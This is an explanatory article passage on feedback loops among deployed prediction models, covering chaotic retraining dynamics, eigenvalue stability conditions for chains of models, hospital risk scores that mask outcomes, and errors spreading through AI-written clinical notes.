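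One of their simulations shows why both numbers matter. The two features have variances of 3 and 7, and the stable model puts a weight of 0.7 on the first. If all learners start with the same weight p on that feature, they stay identical, and each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

exp(−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))

The odds fall when p is above 0.7 and rise when it is below. The size of the correction depends on η(1 + L), because every learner corrects its model at once and the outcome then moves in the opposite direction. When p is close to 0.7, each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the gap shrinks as long as L is below about 8.5.

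Piliouras and Yu report chaotic behaviour at L = 14 with that learning rate. Starting from a weight of 0.20, the formula gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.59 over the next nine rounds. The chaos persisted in their simulations when the learners had only noisy estimates of the gradient. A learning rate of 0.03 would make the weights converge at this level of influence, but a learner would have to know L to choose it. If each fund has an influence of 0.5, a rate that works for 10 funds fails for 28.

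The number of learners matters only through their total influence, L. A single learner with an influence of 14 would behave like 28 learners with 0.5 each, provided they all start alike. Learners that retrained fully in every round would become unstable at a much lower total influence, once L exceeded 1, because L would then act like a feedback coefficient of −L in the single-model recursion.

"Chaos" here means Li–Yorke chaos, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. Piliouras and Yu prove that this happens by starting all the learners with the same model, which reduces the system to a recursion in one number. They show that with enough influence this recursion has a cycle that repeats every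 three rounds, and Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that such a cycle implies chaos.

This result is weaker than it may sound. An uncountable set can be so small that a randomly chosen starting point almost never belongs to it, and the proof does not cover learners who start with different models. The simulations suggest that ordinary starting points can also lead to erratic behavior, but they use synthetic data. Piliouras and Yu do not estimate the collective influence in any real market, and a value of 14 would be very large. At that value, if all the learners raised their weight on an indicator by 0.01, its effect on the outcome would fall by 0.14.

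### Steady averages and erratic models

The ten weights listed above average 0.68, close to the stable value of 0.7, although the system never settles there. In each round, the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to the gap between p and 0.7. If this logarithm stays within fixed limits, its average change must approach zero over many rounds, so the average of p must approach 0.7.

The same thing happens in a simpler setting that Piliouras and Yu's proof builds on. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analysed a large population of drivers who choose between two roads and learn from the travel times. As the population grows, the traffic becomes unstable and then chaotic, but the average traffic on each road still converges exactly to its equilibrium value. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut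 and colleagues, 2021) extended this to a much larger class of learning rules and to any learning rate. It also identified games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so the starting point determines whether the traffic settles.

Chotibut and colleagues show that when the population is large, almost everyone can take one road in one round and the other road in the next. Each road then carries its proper share on average, but nearly every driver is always in a traffic jam. The average travel time can become as high as possible, even in games where the equilibrium is the best outcome a planner could achieve. Prediction errors behave similarly. In the ten rounds above, the mean squared error is about 42% higher than it would be if all learners used the stable weight of 0.7.

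Farina and Perdomo also extend their theorem on stable mixtures to several operators. Suppose every operator uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data for T rounds, and then one of those rounds is picked at random and all the operators deploy the models they used in it. On average over this choice, no operator could have done better with a single fixed model by more than the largest regret divided by T. The theorem holds for any number of operators, even if their data and losses differ, and however strongly they influence one another.

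The random choice has to be made jointly. Suppose one app sends its users over a bridge while another sends its users through a tunnel, and they swap routes every round. Traffic was therefore split between the two routes in every past round. If each app now picked one of its old models at random, independently of the other, both would choose the same route half the time, which never happened in the rounds the theorem describes. Separate companies would therefore have to coordinate to use the stable mixture. Without coordination, the theorem applies only to their past rounds, and they can't use it to choose which model to deploy next.

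The guarantee also doesn't cover the chaotic learners, which keep a constant learning rate and, as Chotibut and colleagues found, have large regret. Even with no-regret algorithms, the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so the models in use can keep changing. This matters because a downstream system usually reads the current state of the world. For example, if a delivery company's scheduling software uses this morning's traffic data, this morning's jam affects its schedule regardless of the year's average traffic.

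### A matrix of effects

In Piliouras and Yu's model, all learners predict the same outcome, so the model does not fit a chain like the one from kidney alerts to mortality scores. Narang and colleagues allow different outcomes, but their condition summarises everything that influences an operator in a single number, so it can't show how an error passes from one system to another.

Hardt provides a suitable tool, although he uses it for one operator. In its general form, his result describes retraining as an affine map, which turns the deployed predictions h into s + Bh. The term s is the stable signal, and B is a linear operator that can let the prediction for one item affect the outcome for another. Nothing in the algebra requires all these predictions to come from the same operator. One can therefore stack the outputs of several systems in one list f and write

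f(t+1) = s + B f(t)

where B is now a *matrix of effects*. The entry in row i and column j says how far system i's average outcome moves when system j's output moves by one unit. The entries on the diagonal are the systems' own feedback coefficients. The others are pass-through over one round of retraining. This description assumes that effects are linear and add up, that every system fits its average outcome exactly, and that all systems retrain at the same time.

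How the models behave together depends on the *eigenvalues* of B. Some patterns of errors keep their proportions from round to round, and each has an eigenvalue, which is the factor by which every round multiplies it. Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1.

This example uses invented numbers. On a shopping site, the upstream system predicts how many people will click on a product, and the downstream system predicts how many will read a review next to it. Higher predictions give the product or the review a better place on the page. Each system has a feedback coefficient of 0.3. The pass-through from product to review is 0.8, and the pass-through from review to product is zero. A logging fault then adds a constant error e to the click counts in every batch of the upstream system's training data.

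Let u and v be the resulting errors in the two systems' predictions, compared with what they would have predicted without the fault. When they have settled, they satisfy

u = 0.3u + e, so u = e/0.7 ≈ 1.43e

v = 0.3v + 0.8u, so v = 0.8u/0.7 ≈ 1.63e

The downstream error is larger than the upstream one, even though the pass-through is below 1, because the downstream system's own feedback amplifies the error it receives. The downstream system's operator would have trouble noticing this. The product's better position attracts real extra readers, so the predictions match the data.

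Now suppose that reviews also affect clicks, with a pass-through of 0.9. The eigenvalues of the matrix are 0.3 ± √(0.8 × 0.9), and the larger is about 1.15, so the errors grow without limit, although each system would be stable alone. With a fault of 10 clicks, the errors develop as follows.

| Round | Product error, one-way chain | Review error, one-way chain | Product error, feedback loop | Review error, feedback loop |
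|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 21.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 27.9 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 37.0 | 28.5 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 46.7 | 38.2 |
| Long run | 14.3 | 16.3 | grows about 15% a round | grows about 15% a round |

The first two rounds are identical because the effect takes time to return. Even a fault that lasted only one round would eventually grow at the same rate.

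In a one-way chain, the eigenvalues are the systems' own feedback coefficients, so the chain settles whenever each system would settle alone, however strong the pass-through is. But a strong pass-through can cause large errors before the chain settles. If the pass-through in the example were 5, a single upstream error of 1 would cause a downstream error of 5 in the next round before fading.

A loop can be stable and still amplify errors badly. With a return pass-through of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.993. The errors settle, but at 70e upstream and 80e downstream, and they take nearly 100 rounds to get halfway there.

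The direction of the effects also matters. If the return pass-through were −0.9, because prominent reviews drew attention away from the product, the errors would swing up and down before settling at 0.58e and 0.66e. Both are smaller than in the one-way chain, since the reviews partly correct the upstream mistake.

### A threshold for networks of models

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, prove a similar result for a much wider range of models. Their "reflexivity matrix" contains an upper limit on how far each operator's best model can move when another operator's model moves by one unit. If the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium. The effects don't have to be linear, but the losses must have the same bowl shape that the single-model theorem requires.

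This condition holds for some stable networks that fail the condition of Narang and colleagues. Suppose four systems form a ring, and each affects only the next one, with a strength of 0.9. An error shrinks by a tenth at each step, so it dies out, and the largest eigenvalue is 0.9. The older condition takes the square root of the sum of the squares of all four effects, which gives 1.8, too large to guarantee stability. This number grows as the ring gets longer, though the errors still die out.

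The matrix contains the sizes of effects but not their signs. The shopping site with the return effect of −0.9 would therefore get the same value, 1.15, as the growing loop, even though its errors settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that a value above 1 does not show that a system is unstable. They add that the entries are hard to measure, because each one is a causal effect and a shock that hits two operators at once can look like one influencing the other.

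A better learning algorithm cannot always fix a system above the threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a family of systems with a largest eigenvalue of 1 + ε and a hidden signal that is either positive or negative. The right models for the two cases are far apart, at a distance proportional to 1/ε, and heavy noise makes it hard to tell which case applies. Whatever algorithm the operators use, their expected excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if they share their data. But the proof only covers the first 1/(2ε) rounds, or three rounds when the eigenvalue is 1.15. The systems were also designed to be difficult, and it is an open question which others can be learned.

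Operators can lower the largest eigenvalue with the regularization penalty from the single-model case, and in the shopping example one operator can do this alone. If the product system's operator adds a penalty of d = 0.4, the largest eigenvalue falls from 1.15 to about 0.98, but that operator's predictions then settle too low.

The shopping example leaves out several things that would change its numbers:

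- **Delays.** If all outcomes took one extra round to arrive, the errors in the loop would grow by about 7% a round instead of 15%.
- **Limits.** A product cannot rise above the top of the page. Growth would stop there, but the errors would remain.
- **Unequal retraining dates.** If the two systems took turns, with the review system always retraining on the effects of the newest product model, the errors would grow by about 25% for each pair of updates.

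A feedback loop can also be hard to spot when effects change over time. Suppose products affect reviews only in odd weeks and reviews affect products only in even weeks, with a pass-through of 1.2 each time. Errors then grow by a factor of about 1.6 over two weeks, even though each week looks harmless on its own, with one-way effects and a largest eigenvalue of 0.3. Hardt's guarantee for effects that vary over time rules this out with the stricter requirement that every round shrink the overall size of any error.

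### When an upstream improvement makes things worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that improving an upstream model can make a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model has retrained on the new inputs. They call such an improvement *self-defeating*. In their systems, the models pass their outputs on directly rather than through the world, which makes the effect easier to isolate.

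They split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. The *upstream error* is what even the best conceivable downstream model would get wrong because of the inputs it receives. The *approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple to make full use of those inputs. The *estimation error* arises because the model learns from limited data. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of the three. For example, more accurate upstream outputs may form a more complicated pattern, which a simple downstream model cannot represent or would need more examples to learn.

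With two upstream models, the value of each depends on the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 frauds at a bank involve stolen cards and 60 involve fake accounts. One detector catches all the stolen cards, another catches all the fake accounts, and a downstream system that combines them catches everything. The first detector's developers then replace it with a version that catches the 60 fake accounts and no stolen cards. The new version catches 20 more frauds than the old one, but the combined system now catches only 60 instead of 100. Both detectors now miss the stolen cards, and retraining the downstream system can't fix this shared error because neither detector gives it any information about those cases.

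Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system that a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's *disparity*, the difference in its position between the two images. Nearer points have a larger disparity, so the system can calculate depth from it. Two downstream models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians in three dimensions.

The original upstream model learned to minimise errors in depth. The new version learned to minimise errors in disparity instead, and its average disparity error on test images fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then retrained the downstream models, using two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. They measured *average precision*, a score up to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

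| Task and detector | With the original upstream model | With the improved upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on those within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on those within 20 metres | 44.10 | 46.14 |

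Car detection became slightly worse with both detectors, probably because most cars are far away and the new upstream model is less accurate at long distances. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 at short distances but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond 20 metres. This counts as upstream error in the decomposition, because the measure by which the upstream model improved gives too little weight to the distances that matter for cars.

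The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test only counted pedestrians within 20 metres, where the upstream model had improved. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet kept its score in three dimensions but lost about two points when scored on a view from above. Both detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues left the distant pedestrians out of the training data, the better upstream model led to better detection, so the downstream model had previously failed to use information that was already available.

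The upstream model improved only on one chosen measure, and a comparison based on depth might have favoured the original. Such a problem would arise the same way in practice, because the team responsible for an upstream model evaluates it by its own measure and may not know which kinds of errors matter to the systems that depend on it.

The same can happen when one model affects another by changing the world. If the invented hospital's kidney alerts worked so well that creatinine stayed normal in nearly everyone, patients would benefit, but the mortality model would lose one of its most useful signals, and retraining could not restore it.

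## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes other models learn from

A *masked outcome* is an event that is missing from the record because someone acted on a prediction and stopped it from happening, such as a kidney injury that an alert helped prevent.

Masked outcomes mislead the next model that learns from those records. In an invented example, 100 patients have low blood pressure and rising lactate, a sign that the body's tissues lack oxygen. Forty would die if none were treated early, and 20 would die if all were. Doctors used to treat a quarter of such patients early, so 35 died. An alert then leads doctors to treat three quarters of them early, and 25 die. The ten prevented deaths are now masked, because nobody can tell which ten survivors would have died without the alert.

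A model trained on the new records learns that these signs carry a 25% risk, although untreated patients are in as much danger as before. Suppose the hospital replaces the old alert with this model and sets the warning threshold at 30%. Patients with these signs no longer trigger a warning, doctors go back to treating a quarter of them, and the death rate returns to 35 in 100.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks stop matching how often events occur. Scotland's health service faced this situation with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that family doctors could already see version 3, and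 might intervene because of it, when version 4 was under development.

An alert can also prevent outcomes that a different model has to learn to predict. Kidney injury, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and pneumonia can all lead to death, so an alert that prevents any of them also leaves fewer deaths in a mortality model's training data. Models that only diagnose what a patient already has are less affected, because later treatment can't change a past diagnosis.

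### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated how much damage this could do in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. They used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated deployments with a program that changed the recorded outcomes as if staff had seen a model's warnings and acted on some of them.

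Two assumed rates represent how staff respond to warnings and how well treatments work. The *intervention rate* is the share of correct warnings that staff act on. The *effective intervention rate* is the share of correct warnings that lead staff to prevent the event. An effective rate of 10% could mean that staff act on every correct warning and succeed one time in ten, or act on a fifth of them and succeed half the time. Vaid and colleagues tried values from 5% to 75%.

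The researchers set each model's threshold to give a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it caught 90% of events. They then measured *specificity*, the share of patients without the event for whom the model gave no warning. All the losses in the table are relative. The examples come from the study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022).

| Simulated use | Relative loss | Example |
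|---|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a mortality model once on data from its own use | 9–39% of specificity | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Hospital builds a mortality model after using a kidney-injury model | 8–15% of specificity | 0.63 to 0.58 |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury and a mortality model together | 1–28% of each model's effective accuracy | 0.49 to 0.35 |

In the retraining example, false alarms per 100 survivors rose from 56 to 73, even though the effective rate was only 5%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected when deaths are missing from the data.

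It is odd that preventing so few deaths reduced specificity so much. Vaid and colleagues write that the loss is directly proportional to the model's use and usefulness, but in their results it grows much more slowly. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, an effective rate of 5% reduced specificity by 20%, and a rate ten times as high reduced it by 31%.

Another assumption probably explains part of the drop in specificity. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model had cleared, so their simulation turned 1% of correct all-clears into deaths. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, the model correctly warns about 90, and an effective rate of 5% prevents four or five of those deaths. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also correctly clears about 400 survivors, and four of them die from neglect. The simulation therefore replaces the prevented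 deaths, which had warning signs, with about as many deaths that had none. To catch 90% of all deaths, including the new ones, the retrained model has to raise many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also harms the model when there is no neglect, but the drop from 0.44 to 0.27 includes the effect of neglect.

The kidney and mortality models form a one-way chain like the one in the invented hospital. The mortality model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. At an effective rate of 5%, the kidney model masked 18 deaths, and the new mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, the kidney model masked 185 deaths, and specificity fell to 0.54. The new mortality model tended to overestimate risk, although masked deaths alone should make a model underestimate it.

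Vaid and colleagues tried two fixes separately. In one, they added a column to the data that recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction for the patient, and in the other, they dropped the patients for whom staff had acted. Both fixes helped somewhat when the kidney model prevented few deaths, but neither made a noticeable difference when it prevented many. Both also require a record of which predictions staff acted on, which hospitals often don't keep.

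When the two models run side by side, they issue predictions about a patient at the same time. The result depends on the simulation's strong assumption that as soon as staff act on one prediction, the other becomes invalid, even if it would have turned out right. *Effective accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct. When staff acted on 10% of warnings, 141 of 23,053 mortality predictions became invalid, and at 75%, 6,962 did. These counts measure how many predictions went out of date, not how many were wrong. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, which is expensive if it requires new blood tests.

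### What hospitals have measured

The simulated losses depend on how often staff follow warnings and how often that helps. In trials of kidney care, both numbers have often been low. In a 2024 trial described by Pharmacy Times (2026), staff followed 33.8% of a specialist kidney team's recommendations, and kidney injuries progressed as often as without the team. In a trial of 180 patients covered in ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, kidney injury developed in 42% of patients who had an early visit from a kidney specialist and 36% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. BigpAK-2, an international trial that used a biomarker to guide care after surgery, was an exception. Staff gave the full package of care to 47% of the patients assigned to it, and fewer patients developed moderate or severe kidney injury.

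A warning hides a patient's risk in the data only if it helps prevent the outcome it predicted. Many real kidney alerts may prevent little harm and so leave the recorded outcomes almost unchanged. They can still alter other models' inputs, such as creatinine.

The closest thing to a field measurement comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which since October 2020 has used a model called CHARTwatch to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. An effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched what happened.

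Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining with values based on these observations. They measured the *AUC* (area under the curve), the usual summary measure for such models. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up. Retraining without the patients who had an alert but no bad outcome seemed to help.

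This is better evidence than a purely assumed rate, but the retraining was still simulated, and the study examined one model's effect on its own data. Nobody seems to have measured how much one hospital model in use has reduced another's accuracy.

*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of models in clinical use, found that most studies did not report accuracy after deployment. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Masked outcomes could explain the declines, but so could a change in the patients or a model that was never very good.

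### Why false alarms can reveal a loop that the AUC hides

A small change in AUC offers limited reassurance because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Staff act when a score crosses a threshold, and that threshold can move even if the ranking stays the same.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a self-fulfilling loop in which a model wrongly predicts that some patients will die, and doctors give them palliative care instead of treatment. Those patients then die, and each wrong prediction enters the training data as a correct one.

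In a simplified version with invented numbers, 100 patients would all survive with normal treatment, and the model wrongly flags 20 of them. Those 20 receive palliative care and die, which leaves 80 survivors in the records. The hospital wants a *false-positive rate* of 20%, meaning that the model should flag 20% of survivors, so it lowers the threshold until the model flags 16 of the 80. Among the next 100 such patients, the model flags 36, the equivalent of the original 20 plus those 16. If the hospital resets the threshold on each new batch, the number rises to 49 and then 59. The model's ranking of patients never changes, so its AUC, measured against what would have happened with normal treatment, doesn't change either.

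Adam and colleagues ran a fuller version on 31,269 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital. They started with a false-positive rate of 20% and reset the threshold after each update. Over 50 updates of a simple statistical model, the AUC stayed steady while the false-positive rate kept rising. It rose fastest when updates used only the newest data and slowest when they included all the earlier data. Keeping old data also steadied the school's dropout predictions. The false-positive rate rose much less when the simulated doctors were sceptical of the model.

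Some loops are visible in the AUC. In another experiment, Adam and colleagues used a more flexible model and kept the patients in order by year. The updated model had a lower AUC than one left unchanged since 1997 when the loop was present, but updating was clearly better without the loop.

False positives are an unreliable warning sign when the model influences patients' outcomes. Adam and colleagues could count them because the model had no influence on the outcomes of their test patients. In a hospital where this loop ran unchecked, every false alarm would end in a death, so the records would show no false alarms. Detecting the loop would require outcomes that the model had not affected, such as those from a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the hospital withholds the model's output.

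### Accurate but harmful, useful but less accurate

A model can also do harm while its accuracy improves, without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

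Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 25% without it. If the two groups are the same size, using the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours raises its AUC from 0.60 to 0.68. The model appears to perform better because more of those patients now die within six months, which widens the difference in survival between the groups.

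The opposite can happen when a hospital starts treating high-risk patients. Suppose two groups of equal size have heart attack rates of 40% and 10%, and nobody has yet received a preventive drug. The hospital gives the drug to the high-risk group, whose rate falls to 20%. The model's AUC then falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged both models by their AUC would withdraw this one, even though it helped prevent heart attacks, and keep the harmful one.

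Checking calibration instead doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the old data and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes. If the model predicted a 40% risk for a group, and 40% had the event both before and after deployment, then either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect.

The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real policies are more complicated, but the examples show that accuracy after deployment isn't enough to tell whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European regulators on monitoring medical AI nevertheless centres on predictive performance.

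Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction harder to undo. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. This patient and similar ones don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model in 2025, the predicted chance of survival for such patients is 0%.

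The new prediction accurately describes what happens to these patients without ECMO. But if ECMO machines have improved since 2020 and could now save a third of these patients, the hospital's data would not show it. The same limitation applies to any other model that learns from these records, such as one that advises doctors on whether intensive care is worthwhile.

### When clinicians' actions are the inputs

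Hospital models learn from outcomes that staff have changed, and they often use the staff's actions as inputs too. A doctor who orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, probably already suspects an infection. A model can use that order as a sign of sepsis without detecting anything the doctor missed.

This seems to have happened with the Epic sepsis model, part of the company Epic's hospital record software. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* cites Epic's chief executive saying the record software serves 54% of patients in the United States. The model calculates a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined its scores for 77,582 stays at the university's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis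 in 3,766 of those stays.

Over the whole stay, the model had an AUC of 0.87. This fell to 0.62 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. For scores from before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first such sign came before the patient met the criteria.

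Some of the fall may reflect how little information is available early in a stay. Becker's Hospital Review also quotes Epic's reply that hospitals with different workflows have published evidence of benefits to patients. Still, a model that performs well only after staff have begun to act can do little to make them act sooner.

A model that relies on staff actions can also pick up errors from another system that influences those actions. Suppose doctors at a hospital order blood cultures for 100 patients a month, 20 of whom have sepsis, so a sepsis model learns to associate a culture order with a 20% risk. The hospital then installs a separate alert for general deterioration, which leads staff to order cultures for another 150 patients, five of whom have sepsis. Sepsis is now present in 25 of the 250 patients with a culture order, or 10%, but the sepsis model still assigns them a 20% risk.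 Staff see two warnings that seem to confirm each other, although the sepsis warning appeared only because the deterioration alert led them to order a culture.

Retraining would lower the estimate to 10% for everyone with a culture order, which would be too low for the patients whose doctors were worried and too high for those whose cultures were ordered because of the alert. The model could distinguish the two groups only if its inputs included the reason staff ordered the test. If the sepsis warning then prompted more tests, and the deterioration model used those as inputs too, the chain would become a feedback loop. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) raises the same concern about models that use nurses' checks of vital signs.

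Another model can also distort the outcomes staff use to judge the sepsis model. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a hospital introducing a model at the same time as something else that prompts the same treatment, such as another model or a new laboratory test. The measured share of the model's warnings that were correct fell below the real share, even when the model itself led to no extra treatment.

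### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both recommend *prediction under intervention*, in which a model estimates a patient's risk of death with a particular treatment and without it, instead of a single risk of death.

The invented patients with low blood pressure and rising lactate show why this helps. For any such group,

observed risk = share treated × risk if treated + share untreated × risk if untreated

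Before the alert, the observed risk was 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%. Afterwards, it was 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%. An ordinary model learns this observed risk, which changes whenever another system changes the share of patients treated. A model that predicts under intervention learns the 20% risk with treatment and the 40% risk without it separately. The alert affects neither, so the model would still show that these patients are in danger without treatment.

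Those two numbers are hard to obtain. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even if the treatment works. Ansari and colleagues point out that simply adding treatment as an input can therefore make matters worse, because the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk.

The best data come from large randomised trials that recorded detailed information about each patient before treatment. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated patients alike on average, apart from the treatment. But trials are expensive and can take years, and withholding a treatment may be unethical.

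With ordinary hospital records, analysts have to correct for the doctors' choices. One method, *inverse probability weighting*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition. If doctors treated 80% of the sickest patients, each untreated patient in that group counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2) and each treated one counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). The weighted treated and untreated groups then contain the same mix of patients. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No test can confirm that they do, and some influences, such as a doctor's unease about how a patient looks, may not be recorded.

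The method also needs some similar patients who had the treatment and some who didn't. In the ECMO example, nobody with that condition has received ECMO since 2020, so reweighting the later records can't show whether it would save such patients. The hospital would need older records, data from elsewhere or a trial.

For chains of models, the records should also show which alerts staff saw and whether they acted on them. Vaid and colleagues recommend this tracking for other reasons, but it would also let analysts account for alerts as one cause of treatment. The tracking would have to cover every alert in the hospital, including those from other vendors.

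Even with good data, prediction under intervention protects only against changes in the treatments included in the model. A model that predicts risk with and without fluids can still go wrong if another system changes who gets antibiotics. Including many treatments is difficult because ten yes-or-no treatments have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which would occur in too few patients to learn from. The approach also doesn't correct misleading inputs, such as creatinine diluted by fluids given because of another system. It therefore suits a single, well-defined decision for which trial data exist, such as whether to give a particular drug, much better than a general deterioration score, which may lead staff to take a dozen different actions.

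## Clinical notes and billing codes written by AI and read by AI

Software that writes in the medical record can change other systems' data even when nothing about the patient changes, whereas a kidney alert affects those data by changing how staff treat the patient. An *AI scribe* records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Coding software then searches the notes for diagnoses the hospital can bill for, and risk models, disease registries and insurers' programs use the results.

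### A wrong phrase on its way through the record

In an invented case, a woman tells her doctor that her mother has heart failure, and an AI scribe writes "history of heart failure". The doctor is running late and signs the note. At the next visit a colleague copies the phrase into a new note, and a summarising tool puts it in a referral letter. A year later the woman has bowel surgery, and the hospital's coding software suggests heart failure as a secondary diagnosis. A risk model reads the code and predicts that she will probably be readmitted within a month.

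The mistake becomes harder to recognise at each step. The signature makes the scribe's phrase look like the doctor's own judgement. Once the phrase has been copied, three documents mention heart failure, and a person or program may count them as three pieces of evidence. The billing code omits the original wording, which was the only clue that the phrase might have referred to a relative.

The text passes directly from one program to the next, so an engineer could in principle trace it. But the risk model's developers see only a signed record and may not know that the hospital uses an AI scribe. Their model then depends on the scribe's output without anyone having documented it, and an update to the scribe could change the model's scores without warning.

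*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes other errors that can spread this way. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list. If a note omits the reason for a plan, a later doctor may follow the plan without knowing why it exists. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a doctor who checks a draft sees only what it contains. If the scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the note reads as though it never came up, and a risk model may score the patient without accounting for it.

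Doctors spread errors by copying old notes long before AI scribes existed, as Sorin and Klang acknowledge. In their commentary, they call for studies that track errors after a doctor signs the note, but they don't measure how often errors spread.

### How many errors doctors catch

Reddy and colleagues, cited by Sorin and Klang, compared 11 AI scribes with human note-takers on five standardised primary care visits. The human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. However, five visits is a small sample, and scores for drafts don't measure how many errors would remain after a doctor's review.

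Figures on how often doctors correct AI-written notes come mainly from the doctors' own reports. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British general practitioners in August 2025, including 141 who used an AI scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documents. Some 41% said they corrected nearly all their documents, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical. More than half still thought the scribe's notes were better than standard ones.

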